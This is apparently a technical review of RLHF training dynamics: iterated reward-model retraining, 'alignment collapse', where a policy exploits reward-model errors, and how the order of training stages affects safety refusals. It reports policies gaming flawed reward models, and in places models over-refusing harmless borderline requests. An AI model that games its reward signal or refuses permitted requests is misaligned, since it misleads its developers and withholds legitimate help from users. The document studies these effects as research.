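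In the limit of very small steps, changing the learning rate changes only how long the policy takes to follow the same path. With sampled gradients, a larger learning rate moves the policy the same distance in fewer batches, so chance has more influence on which of two nearly equal answers gets ahead. Larger groups reduce that influence and make a rare answer more likely to appear.

All these effects depend on when training stops. Gai and colleagues note that stopping early can preserve variety and improve the success rate over many attempts, but often lowers the accuracy of a single attempt. The first table in this section shows the same trade-off, since geometry is most common when the model still gets a quarter of its answers wrong.

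Repeated runs provide only indirect evidence about these effects. Razin and colleagues trained each combination of policy and reward model three times and reported means and standard deviations, which makes it less likely that chance differences between seeds explain the slow progress under the squeezed reward. But they measured average reward, which would be the same for a run that settled on algebra as for one that settled on geometry. The confidence interval from Cheng and colleagues describes variation between questions rather than between training runs. To measure the seed's effect, an experimenter would have to train several copies of one checkpoint with different seeds and compare which correct methods each copy prefers.

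## What happens when the reward model and the policy are retrained in turn

In iterated RLHF, developers update the reward model as the policy changes. People compare the new policy's responses, and developers use these comparisons to refit the reward model, then train the policy again. Each policy therefore influences the next reward model, which is used to train the next policy. A chance effect in the first round may fade, persist or grow over later rounds.

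Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the procedure as a loop. It starts with the SFT model, π_0, and in round k the engineers

1. sample pairs of responses from the last policy, π_(k−1), and have judges choose between them;
2. combine these comparisons with those from earlier rounds;
3. fit a new reward model, always starting from the same checkpoint;
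4. combine it with earlier reward models, if they want to;
5. pick starting weights for the policy and train it on the resulting reward, which gives π_k.

Steps 2, 4 and 5 leave open how much of the past to carry forward.

| What passes between rounds | Least history | Intermediate | Most history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest round only | A fixed number, drawn equally from all rounds | All rounds pooled |
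| Reward model | Newest only | Average of all the models' weights | Mean or minimum of all the models' scores |
| Policy's starting weights | SFT model | A point between the last round's starting and final weights | Last policy |

Choosing the first option in every row still leaves one link between rounds, because the last policy writes the responses that people compare next.

### Stable points

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, study models like the bank's, which change the data that their developers later fit them to. Wolf and colleagues point out that the theory covers iterated RLHF, with the reward model as the predictor. A reward model with parameters φ trains a policy, and that policy produces a distribution of responses, D(φ). Retraining repeats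 the step

φ_(t+1) = the φ that minimises the average loss on D(φ_t)

A reward model is a stable point if retraining the policy and then the reward model leaves the reward model unchanged. Such a reward model is the best fit to the responses of the policy it trained.

A stable point need not have the lowest possible loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast chance exceeds 50%. Repeated refitting from a forecast of 50% gives 70%, 74%, 74.8% and eventually 75%, where the forecast is exactly right. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, because a more biased coin is easier to predict. By analogy, the reward model with the lowest loss might be one that trains a policy to write responses whose ratings are easy to predict. Neither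 reaching a stable point nor minimising the loss guarantees that people like the responses.

Retraining reaches a stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some amount γ. Its gradient must change smoothly, at a rate of at most S. And the data must not be too sensitive to the model, so that moving the parameters by a distance d shifts the distribution by at most εd. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one refit then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

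ε S / γ

If this factor is below one, there is a single stable point, and retraining converges to it wherever it starts. With a factor of one half, ten rounds shrink an initial difference about a thousandfold. The result of iterated RLHF would then stop depending on the training history. Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions doesn't hold.

RLHF probably violates at least two of these conditions. A neural reward model's loss is not strongly convex. Wolf and colleagues add that a small change in the reward can greatly change the policy that PPO finds, so the sensitivity condition generally fails too. In the exact solution, the sensitivity grows as the KL penalty shrinks. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.0001, raising one response's reward by 0.001 multiplies its odds by about 22,000.

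The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Restarting the policy from the SFT model in every round roughly satisfies this assumption, apart from random seeds. If the policy continues from its last weights, its responses depend on every earlier reward model as well as the current one, and the theorem no longer applies.

### A loop that settles and a loop that cycles

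Both outcomes occur in the three-response example from the discussion of reward models. Judges prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but split evenly between A and C. Suppose the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability. In each round, the engineers fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to unlimited comparisons of the last policy's responses, then set the next policy to the exact solution for that reward model and the original reference policy.

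With β = 1, the probabilities settle at about 0.53 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.25 for C. With β = 0.1, they never settle:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An even mixture of responses gives A the highest score. Once nearly every response is A, the comparisons mostly measure how the other responses do against A, so C, which ties with A, becomes common again. When A and C are equally common, B loses to one as often as it beats the other, so its score catches up with theirs and the cycle starts again. The judges' preferences never change, but engineers who stop after round 4 get a model that nearly always answers A, while those who stop two rounds later get one that answers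 C half the time.

Pooling an equal number of comparisons from every round stops the cycle. The policy moves to A in the first round, so later rounds mostly compare A with itself and add little information. The first round's evenly spread comparisons stay in the data, so the policy stays at A.

### How the policy steers the next reward model

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats this retraining as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Such games are a kind of bilevel problem, where the solution of an inner optimisation enters an outer one. In the paper's version, the policy is the leader and the refitted reward model is the follower. According to the paper, some earlier formulations made the reward model the leader.

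Let θ be the policy's weights and φ*(θ) the parameters that best fit comparisons of its responses. J(θ, φ) is the usual RLHF objective. The leader's objective allows for the refit:

F(θ) = J( θ, φ*(θ) )

Changing θ affects F in two ways, so the chain rule gives two terms:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

When the reward model and the policy are retrained in turn, the gradient of the policy's reward has two terms. The first is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the parameter-steering term, measures how a change in the policy alters the next reward model and how much that changes the policy's reward. PPO and similar algorithms leave out the parameter-steering term.

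Gauthier and colleagues rewrite the second term as an addition to each response's reward. Let I(y) be the direction in which the best-fitting parameters move when response y gets slightly more weight in the data, and let g be the direction that most increases the average reward of the policy's responses. The full gradient is then the ordinary policy gradient for the reward

r(y) + g · I(y)

A response gets a bonus if training on it would make the next reward model score the policy's responses higher.

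A simplified case shows how this bonus can improve the policy, even though it appears to encourage manipulation of the reward model. Suppose judges give each response a numerical rating equal to its true quality U(y), and the reward model minimises squared error. If the reward model includes an adjustable constant, its errors on the policy's responses average zero at the best fit, so their average reward equals their average true quality. F is then exactly the objective the developer wants, even if many individual scores are wrong.

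This guarantee doesn't hold when the reward model is trained on comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss determines only the differences between scores, so the average score need not reflect average quality. Gauthier and colleagues derive a similar formula for comparisons between the policy's responses and those of a reference policy, but in that setting a bonus for making the reward model give higher scores need not favour better responses.

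### How ignoring the steering term can lead to collapse

Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the results reinforces them. Their clearest proof uses a linear reward model, where a response is a point y, its reward is w · y for some weights w, and a penalty of (β/2)‖y‖² replaces the KL penalty. The policy maximises the penalised reward at y = w/β, which has the same direction as w. Refitting the reward model on that response changes w only along y. The reward model and the policy therefore keep the first reward model's direction, however many new ratings the judges provide.

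In a two-dimensional example, the ideal response lies 2 from the origin, and true quality at a distance d from the ideal is 10 exp(−0.3d²). β is 0.2, and the first reward model points 30 degrees away from the ideal. The best response in that direction has a quality of 7.4. With small initial weights and a small learning rate, however, the policy passes this point and settles 3.6 from the origin, where the quality is 2.6.

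The reward model also predicts 2.6 for the final response, so it has no error on its training data. But it wrongly predicts that a response slightly nearer the origin would be worse. The policy produced such responses as it moved outward, but each refit uses only the latest one. Including the earlier responses wouldn't fix the error, because a linear score can't rise and then fall along a line. A different first reward model would have sent the policy in a different direction. If the policy's updates had accounted for the refit, their objective would have been true quality minus the penalty, and the policy would have ended within 0.1 of the ideal.

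### Putting the steering term back

The exact steering term requires inverting an enormous matrix, so Gauthier and colleagues propose an approximation called foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). It estimates how training on a response would change that response's own score. With numerical ratings, the correction to the reward is proportional to

−( r(y) − U(y) ) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

where ∇r(y) is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. It no longer favours responses that would make the reward model more generous to others, which is arguably an improvement on the exact term.

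This "relaxed" version requires the true quality, U(y), during policy training. A developer who had U(y) for every response would have little need for a reward model. The "lookahead" version therefore estimates the reward model's error from how scores changed in the last refit. If a response's score fell, the reward model was probably overrating it, so the correction lowers its reward further.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the relaxed version with a small neural reward model and responses represented by ten numbers. Ordinary training approached the best response and then drifted away, while FPO converged to it. Repeating the experiment with five seeds gave the same result.

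They then trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds, with one prompt per round. In each round, the policy wrote eight short responses, the training procedure selected the one with the highest score, with or without the correction, and the policy trained on it. The judge was a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

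| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead version is the only one a developer could use with real judges, and its advantage is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method had only one training seed, so the p-values account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs.

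The simulated judge makes the relaxed version's larger gain hard to interpret. It rated a response by its probability under the original Llama model, so the correction pulled the policy towards text that the original model might have written. Some of the gain may therefore come from changing the model less. Some may also come from caution, since the relaxed model sometimes declines to answer in the published examples, and the instructions to Qwen penalised confident falsehoods. The comparisons also leave out the original Llama model, so they can't show whether ordinary training made its answers less truthful, as would be expected under alignment collapse.

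### The assumption of a single best fit

The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, so that each policy has a single best reward model. If several reward models fit equally well, the starting weights and the optimiser determine which one a refit finds. φ*(θ) is then not a function of the policy alone, and the steering term has no single value. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models were about equally accurate but disagreed about the best summary, which suggests that there are normally several equally good fits.

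Gauthier and colleagues checked the assumption at 81 points during training of the small neural reward model, and it failed at every one. They also found that the simple approximation and the version that uses the matrix inverse gave gradients pointing in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. This agreement supports the approximation, but it doesn't show that either version measures the true steering effect, because where the loss curves downwards, the matrix formula no longer describes how a best fit moves.

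The Llama experiment trained only the reward model's last layer. The score is linear in that layer's weights, so the loss is convex and the assumption is much closer to true. A developer who retrains the whole reward model loses this advantage.

A policy affects the next reward model whether or not the best fit is unique, and ordinary training does not account for that effect. The exact formula depends on the assumption of uniqueness, as does the claim that following the formula leads to a well-defined equilibrium.

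### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues tested different ways of retraining the reward model and the policy in turn. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. They used a gold reward model with seven billion parameters to supply the preferences and measure the final quality. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, fitted a reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most configurations with eight seeds and one with four.

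The most successful method pooled all the comparisons and restarted the policy from the SFT model in every round. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, and the gold score at a given KL divergence rose. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained with every method after the fourth.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the SFT model. By the fourth round, the score stayed above zero at such distances with every method of combining comparisons, as long as the policy restarted each round. Pooling gave the best scores, particularly between 50 and 200 nats.

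Pooling may help because it preserves comparisons of earlier policies' responses, or because it provides more data. By round four, the pooled reward model had about four times as many comparisons as the others. When the total was held constant, sampling equally from all the rounds did only slightly better than using the newest round alone. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of data, as Wolf and colleagues also conclude.

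Combining reward models helped less. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or weights worked about as well as using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, taking the mean or the minimum of the scores worked much better, and by the fourth round it came close to the results of pooling.

The results depended heavily on the policy's starting weights. When the researchers sampled comparisons from all rounds and restarted from the SFT model, the policy improved in every round. When they used the same sampling rule but continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

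Starting each policy from weights between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average. But it didn't match restarting, and it couldn't recover the seeds that had overoptimised most. It did benefit from the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect it might match restarting after more rounds.

A better reward model can't repair a bad policy. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to prolonged training, which makes the policy's responses less varied and leaves the new reward model few good ones to reinforce. The policy's weights therefore still carry damage from a reward model that the engineers have already replaced.

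The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the weights. The two policies also generate different responses for the next round of comparisons, so by the third round they are being trained against different reward models. A cleaner test would fit one reward model and use it to train both the SFT model and the damaged policy.

Continuing looks better in other work. In Ackermann and colleagues' ablation, policies that continued training after a reference reset improved, and Huang and colleagues proved that resets can help. That proof assumes a correct reward and a strong penalty within each round. Wolf and colleagues used imperfect reward models and a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from its reference lost only 0.02 points of reward. With a penalty this weak, little besides the learning rate and the number of steps limited how far the policy moved in a round.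 Restarting kept that movement from accumulating across rounds. The gap between restarting and continuing might be much smaller with a stronger penalty, or if engineers stopped each round before the gold score fell.

The small size of the models is another limitation. Wolf and colleagues cite a finding by Gao and colleagues that the policy's size did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve, but that finding was for a single round. The results for interpolation and for combined reward models changed noticeably when the reward model grew from 70 to 160 million parameters. The ranking of recipes might change again with models thousands of times larger.

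The simulated judge also makes the problem easier than it would be with people. A single gold reward model scores every response, so its preferences can't form cycles or reflect disagreement between judges. Its scoring also stays the same in every round. A policy could learn to exploit the gold model's errors, and this would appear in the results as an improvement.

### Whether retraining corrects errors or entrenches them

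When a reward model overrates a kind of response, the policy produces more of it, so judges see many more examples. If the judges are honest, they should mark these down, and the next reward model should score them lower. The error persists through retraining only if something prevents this correction or makes it come too late.

Gauthier and colleagues describe two such problems without always separating them. In the main text, they say that retraining reinforces the errors the policy exploits, as happens in the linear example, where the reward model cannot represent true quality. In an informal account in the appendix, they allow that the reward model may correct each error, but only after the policy has moved on to another. The cycle between A, B and C resembles this second process. More frequent retraining would help with the second problem, but not if the reward model can't represent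 the right answer.

Their own ablations support correction when the reward model is large enough. The small neural reward model, with two hidden layers of 32 units, left the policy far from the best response. Widening the layers to 256 units largely removed the problem without a steering term.

Keeping all the old data also helped. The run collected five new ratings in each of 4,000 rounds, and keeping the full history brought ordinary training close to the optimum. Keeping only the last 500 ratings, from the most recent hundred rounds, did not consistently prevent collapse. Wolf and colleagues' very different experiment also supports pooling old and new data, so the case for it is fairly strong.

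Correction may work less well with real preference data than in either experiment. Both experiments used a consistent simulated judge, so a large enough reward model could in principle fit every preference. But a larger reward model can't remove the conflicts that arise when many people's preferences are averaged, so its scores would still depend on which responses the policy writes.

The evidence that retraining corrects errors is strongest when engineers use a few rounds, pool the comparisons across rounds, restart the policy and have a reward model large enough for the task. Retraining is more likely to entrench errors in a long run that discards old comparisons and never restarts the policy. Neither paper tests such a run at the scale of a commercial model.

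### When people's judgements change too

In the discussion so far, the policy changes which responses people judge but not their standards. But people may also come to like a style because they see it every day, or grow tired of it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies retraining when the model influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a video platform predicts that people will watch a video for longer, it displays that video more prominently, which increases the time people spend watching it.

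Hardt assumes that the average outcome is a stable signal s, which doesn't depend on the model, plus b times the model's current prediction f_t. The model minimises squared error plus a penalty of δf² that keeps predictions small. Each refit then gives

f_(t+1) = ( s + b f_t ) / (1 + δ)

Each round multiplies the influence of the starting model by b/(1 + δ). If the absolute value of b is less than 1 + δ, this influence shrinks towards zero and the predictions converge to s/(1 + δ − b).

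The same equation could describe judges whose ratings move towards the reward model's scores as they get used to the policy's style. Suppose a response has a stable signal of 1 and there is no penalty. If b is 0.5, the response's score converges to 2, and the effect of the first reward model halves each round. If b is 2, any difference between two starting points doubles each round. Adding a penalty with δ = 3 then makes the score converge to 0.5. The penalty shrinks every score by the same proportion, so the ranking of responses still follows the stable signal.

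Unlike the result of Perdomo and colleagues, this one doesn't require the model's influence to be small. Hardt shows that even a weak stable signal can determine the ranking despite strong feedback, if the penalty is large enough. But the model must be flexible enough to fit each response separately, so that a change in how often responses appear doesn't affect their scores. The linear reward model above fails this condition. Hardt also extends the analysis to language models that train repeatedly on a mixture of real and generated text, and works out when their initial state stops affecting them.

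Training can reach the same result from any starting point, and that result can still be unfair. Suppose two styles have the same stable signal of 1, but familiarity raises people's ratings more for the first (b = 0.9) than for the second (b = 0.5). Without a penalty, their scores converge to 10 and 2. The first style would end 8 points ahead in every run, wherever the run started. A developer could predict this outcome, but rerunning the training with new seeds would not reveal the distortion.

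Three successive models are enough to estimate b, the strength of the feedback. If a response's score goes from 0 to 1 to 1.5, the second change is half the first, so b is 0.5 when there is no penalty. The calculation fails if people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the model, because the ratio then mixes the two effects. In RLHF, a developer would also have to average several refits per round because results differ between seeds.

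## How the order of training stages changes the final model

Iterated RLHF repeats one kind of stage, but most recipes also chain different kinds, such as further pretraining, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so swapping two stages can change the final model even if both orders use the same data for the same number of steps. With exact optimisation, RLHF rounds that use fixed rewards and reset the reference model to the latest policy give the same final policy in either order, but with ordinary gradient steps the order usually matters.

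### One step on each of two losses

Let θ stand for all the model's weights, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients of two losses, A and B, at the starting point. One step on A with learning rate η moves the weights to θ − ηg_A. At this new point, B's gradient is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A, where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss. This matrix describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. A step on B from the new point gives

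θ_AB = θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

Taking the steps in the opposite order gives

θ_BA = θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B

The two results share everything except the last term, so

θ_AB − θ_BA = η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

apart from smaller terms of order η³.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, which starts at 0. Loss A is (θ − 1)²/2, which pulls the weight towards 1, and loss B is (θ + 1)²/2, which pulls it towards −1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a step on A followed by a step on B ends at −0.01, and the reverse order ends at 0.01. The difference is −0.02, as the formula predicts. With ten steps on each loss, the two orders end at −0.42 and 0.42, because ten steps are enough for the second stage to undo much of the first.

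The difference vanishes to this order when H_B g_A equals H_A g_B. That happens if the two losses depend on separate sets of weights, if one loss is a constant multiple of the other, or if both gradients stay constant over the step. Perpendicular gradients aren't enough, since a step on A can still change B's gradient. Even when the weights differ, a test may not show it, because the effect on a test loss depends on how far the difference in weights points along that loss's gradient.

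### When a stage generates its own training data

When the later stage is reinforcement learning, the earlier one changes the responses it trains on as well as its gradient. If stage B maximises the expected reward E[r(y)] over the policy's own responses, its matrix of second derivatives has two parts:

H_B = −E[ r(y) ∇² log π(y) ] − E[ r(y) ∇ log π(y) ∇ log π(y)ᵀ ]

Part of the effect of training order would remain if the responses had been recorded in advance. The other part arises because updating the weights changes how often the policy produces each response, so an experiment that replays recorded responses in both orders leaves it out.

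The order of training stages can matter mainly because it changes which responses are available to reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a prompt 1% of the time, and a single adjustable number sets the log-odds of that answer. An SFT stage adds 2 to the log-odds, and a reinforcement-learning stage follows the gradient flow for 20 units of time, with a reward of 1 for the right answer. The model ends up right 59% of the time if SFT comes first, but only 8.5% of the time if SFT comes second, because reinforcement learning then starts with almost no right answers to reinforce. SFT changes the log-odds by the same amount in both orders, so the whole difference comes from the responses available to reinforcement learning.

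Sampling makes the difference larger still, and with a learned reward model the order of stages can change the reward too.

### Where a small order effect appears

The formula gives a direction in weight space, and Sweeney (2026) asks in *Commutator Memory* which outputs that direction affects. A commutator is the difference between the results of doing two operations in one order and in the reverse order. Sweeney splits the predicted difference in test loss into one score per vocabulary token and calls these scores the commutator memory of the two data sources.

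Most of the experiments used ordinary next-token training on pairs of text types, such as code and news, with four models of one to eight billion parameters. The models trained on each text type for one to eight steps of plain gradient descent, small enough for the formula to hold. In 18 cases per model, the formula correctly predicted the better order every time for two models and 72% of the time for a third. Simpler predictions based on the angle between the two gradients or on their sizes were right 11% to 56% of the time.

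The effect was concentrated in a small part of the vocabulary, with 0.3% to 1.5% of tokens accounting for 80% of the total score on average. For code and news, these tokens included names such as "Facebook" and "Washington"; for code and legal text, nine of the top 20 tokens were digits. Random directions in weight space also produce concentrated scores, so concentration alone is weak evidence. The measured difference between the two trained models is better evidence because it shared 82% to 99% of its top 20 tokens with the prediction, compared with 35% to 49% for random directions.

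Sweeney then took the ten tokens with the largest predicted share of the gap in test loss between the two orders and reduced their training weight by 90%. In a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, this closed a median 32% of the gap. Doing the same to equally common tokens with predicted shares near zero closed 0.2%. This supports a causal link between the high-share tokens and the gap, although most of the gap remained.

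The training order can also usually be inferred from the weights if both trained models are available. Sweeney compared the difference between the two models with the predicted direction and correctly identified which order produced which model in 66 of 72 cases. Given only one of the two, the method did no better than chance for three of the four models tested.

These effects were small and faded quickly. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap in test loss was too small to measure reliably in 62 of 90 trials. In a separate test, both versions of the four-billion-parameter model trained for 16 more steps on a third source. The initial difference was in the predicted direction in 18 of 20 runs. Among those 18, the median share of the difference that remained was 27% after four steps and 7% after 16. In some runs, the difference reversed sign. Sweeney does not claim that the order changed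 scores on mathematics or coding benchmarks.

In a further experiment with DPO, subtracting the predicted difference from the weights of the model trained first on A closed a median 77% of the gap between the two models on held-out preference data. This worked when the prediction was calculated from the same batches that had trained the models. For reinforcement learning, Sweeney used a GRPO-like objective on a half-billion-parameter model, with recorded responses and rewards calculated by formula. Corrections calculated from different recorded responses did not transfer. Because the responses were fixed, the experiment couldn't measure how an earlier stage changes the responses the policy generates.

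Language models are commonly trained with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and a count of steps. Sweeney found earlier that this makes the order effect proportional to the learning rate η instead of η², so halving η halves the effect, whereas under plain gradient descent it would quarter it. The formula for plain gradient descent correctly predicted the better order under AdamW only 57% of the time after 20 steps. It explains why the order of stages matters, but it isn't a practical way to forecast the result of a long run.

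### What a model reads last in pretraining

Lu and colleagues found much larger order effects in their experiment, where the web and safety branches matched after SFT but diverged in DPO. Those branches had different text in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. To test the effect of order, the researchers trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders, and then put both through identical SFT and DPO. The table shows how many percentage points each new branch's refusal rate fell during DPO on three sets of harmful requests.

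| Order of late pretraining | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest-unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

Putting the safety text last improved the result by 10 to 19 points. Later training on ordinary text removed most of the protection. This is consistent with the simple example of two losses, where the second stage partly undoes the first.

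The kind of text also mattered, and safety text was not the only kind that helped. Synthetic educational text protected refusal on some tests, and after DPO its branch was statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch. Mathematical text and a second kind of filtered web text gave no protection. Discussions of how AI models ought to behave had almost no overall effect, even though they contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text. Extra pretraining on ordinary text also helped a little, since a branch that went straight to SFT lost 37.8 points, compared with 32.2 for the web branch.

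Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO, using a program to check answers and a KL penalty towards the SFT checkpoint. When trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the branches reached similar accuracy (59.4% and 58.7%), but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, accuracy was again almost equal, while refusal fell by 18.2 points in the web branch and 10.5 points in the safety branch. Neither task rewards or penalises refusal, so these losses were side effects.

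The size of the gap depends on the later training. When DPO used about 20,000 votes from human users of a chatbot comparison site instead of 60,000 AI-scored pairs, the gap shrank from 8.2 points to 2.3, partly because this shorter run removed much less refusal from either branch. In a one-billion-parameter model from another family, Pythia, the gap was 14.8 points, but the two branches were less well matched after SFT.

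The most important negative result is that the gap shrank as earlier pretraining grew longer. The same 500-million-token window produced a gap of 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 points after four trillion. (These figures include test prompts that overlap with the safety text, which is why the first is higher than 8.2.) The middle estimate has a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds, so it could easily be zero. Shortening the window at the earliest fork also reduced the gap, which was still clear with 50 million tokens but almost absent with five million. The size of the last window relative to earlier pretraining therefore seems to matter, and a few hundred million special tokens at the end of a very long run may have no measurable effect.

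The safety text also did not change the model's values in general. In tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the ranking of the branches changed with the scoring method. Tests of expressed values and personality showed no consistent shift either. The effect that survived DPO was a broad tendency to refuse, which extended to harmless borderline requests. The safety branch also scored about 0.9 points lower on four capability tests, and its answers differed at most weakly from the web branch's in how harmful they were.

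Lu and colleagues checked whether DPO had simply changed the safety branch's weights less than the other branch's. DPO changed both by almost exactly the same relative amount in the one pair of runs they examined, and the mechanism remains unknown.

### Equal accuracy before reinforcement learning

Acikgoz and colleagues studied how two ways of learning from a teacher model affect later reinforcement learning. They trained some copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT on the teacher's correct solutions, and others with on-policy distillation from the same teacher. They then trained all the copies with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers.

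The distilled and SFT models began reinforcement learning with similar accuracy, though the SFT models were slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps, every distilled model scored higher (38.5% to 43.1%) than every SFT model (33.4% to 36.8%). The SFT models had stopped improving by about step 100, while the distilled models were still improving at the end. These ranges cover different checkpoints, not repeated runs with new seeds, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the same run were repeated.

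The SFT and distilled models overlapped in entropy, the usual measure of how varied a model's responses are, and some SFT models that began with higher entropy finished lower. This counts against the explanation that SFT makes responses less varied and so gives reinforcement learning less to choose from. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest instead that distillation helps because it trains the student on its own responses, as reinforcement learning will do later. Their experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the two methods also differ in what the teacher provides.

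Longer distillation before reinforcement learning sometimes produced a worse final model. The checkpoint from step 50 of distillation was the most accurate both before and after reinforcement learning, finishing at 43.1%. Later checkpoints matched the teacher more closely but had already lost accuracy. Reinforcement learning recovered only part of that loss, and they finished between 38.5% and 40.8%.

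Weaker evidence suggests that long chains of stages make later learning harder in general. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a small model through SFT on general instructions, mathematics, code and safety, in that order. After each stage, they gave a copy the same small amount of training on a new task. The score on that task fell from 71.0 for the original model to 60.7 after the safety stage. The published table covers only this sequence and has no error bars. The largest drop came with the safety stage, and a single sequence can't show whether the cause was that stage's content or the number of stages before it.

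### DPO before or after reinforcement learning

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* compares the two orders directly. The researchers used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters. SFT always came first. DPO used the two groups' answers as a preference pair. GRPO had no KL penalty and used a rule instead of a reward model. For each prompt, the rule picked one group's answer at random, in proportion to the groups' shares of the training set, and rewarded responses that matched it.

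The main measure is amplification. If 70% of the training answers side with Democrats and 85% of the model's answers do, the model has amplified the imbalance by 15 points. The table shows amplification on reworded training questions, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. These averages were calculated from the published results.

| Stages after SFT | Average amplification (points) |
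|---|---|
| DPO only | 16.5 |
| GRPO only | 8.9 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 |

Ending training with DPO gave 8.5 points more amplification than ending with GRPO. Ending with DPO gave more amplification in eight of the nine combinations of model and group. The exception was the Qwen model with education, where ending with GRPO gave more.

However, the two orders also differ in which algorithm learned from the imbalance, because only the last stage used the unbalanced data and every earlier stage used an even mixture. The first two rows suggest that this difference explains most of the result, since DPO alone amplified 7.7 points more than GRPO alone. Training with the other algorithm first lowered the amplification by about four points in both cases.

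The researchers suggest that the figure is low when GRPO follows DPO because DPO tends to make the model very confident. The eight responses that GRPO samples for each prompt then often agree, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. If the model picks one option 98% of the time, all eight agree 85% of the time. If it picks one of two options 60% of the time, all eight agree less than 2% of the time. The explanation is plausible, but the main experiment didn't vary confidence separately.

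On questions that training had not covered, the order had no consistent effect. Amplification was higher with DPO last in six of the nine combinations and lower in three, and the average difference was only about 1.4 points. The ranking of the sequences can also change if the score uses the model's full probabilities instead of its most likely answer.

A second experiment kept the imbalance in every stage before the last. The researchers trained 11 versions of each model with different party leanings, then looked for a final mixture that would restore an even balance. When DPO came before GRPO, no mixture worked for four of the 11 Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions. With GRPO first, the numbers were three, seven and zero. A second round of SFT worked for every version of all three models. Combining DPO and GRPO often made an old preference harder to remove,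 but which order was worse depended on the model.

### What carries over to RLHF with a learned reward model

These experiments used next-token training, DPO, or reinforcement learning with program-calculated rewards. None trained a policy against a reward model fitted to human choices. The order formula applies unchanged to RLHF as long as the reward model and reference policy stay fixed. After a reference reset, the first stage also changes the second stage's loss.

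The DPO results should probably be applied to RLHF with caution. DPO trains on recorded pairs, so a checkpoint's history affects how it learns from each pair but not which pairs it sees. In RLHF, the reward model scores the model's own responses, so a model that rarely refuses produces few refusals to be scored. This could widen a gap like the one between the web and safety branches, or narrow it if the reward model scored refusals of harmful requests highly. The reinforcement-learning runs of Lu and colleagues did use the policy's own responses, but their reward covered only arithmetic, so refusal behaviour could drift.

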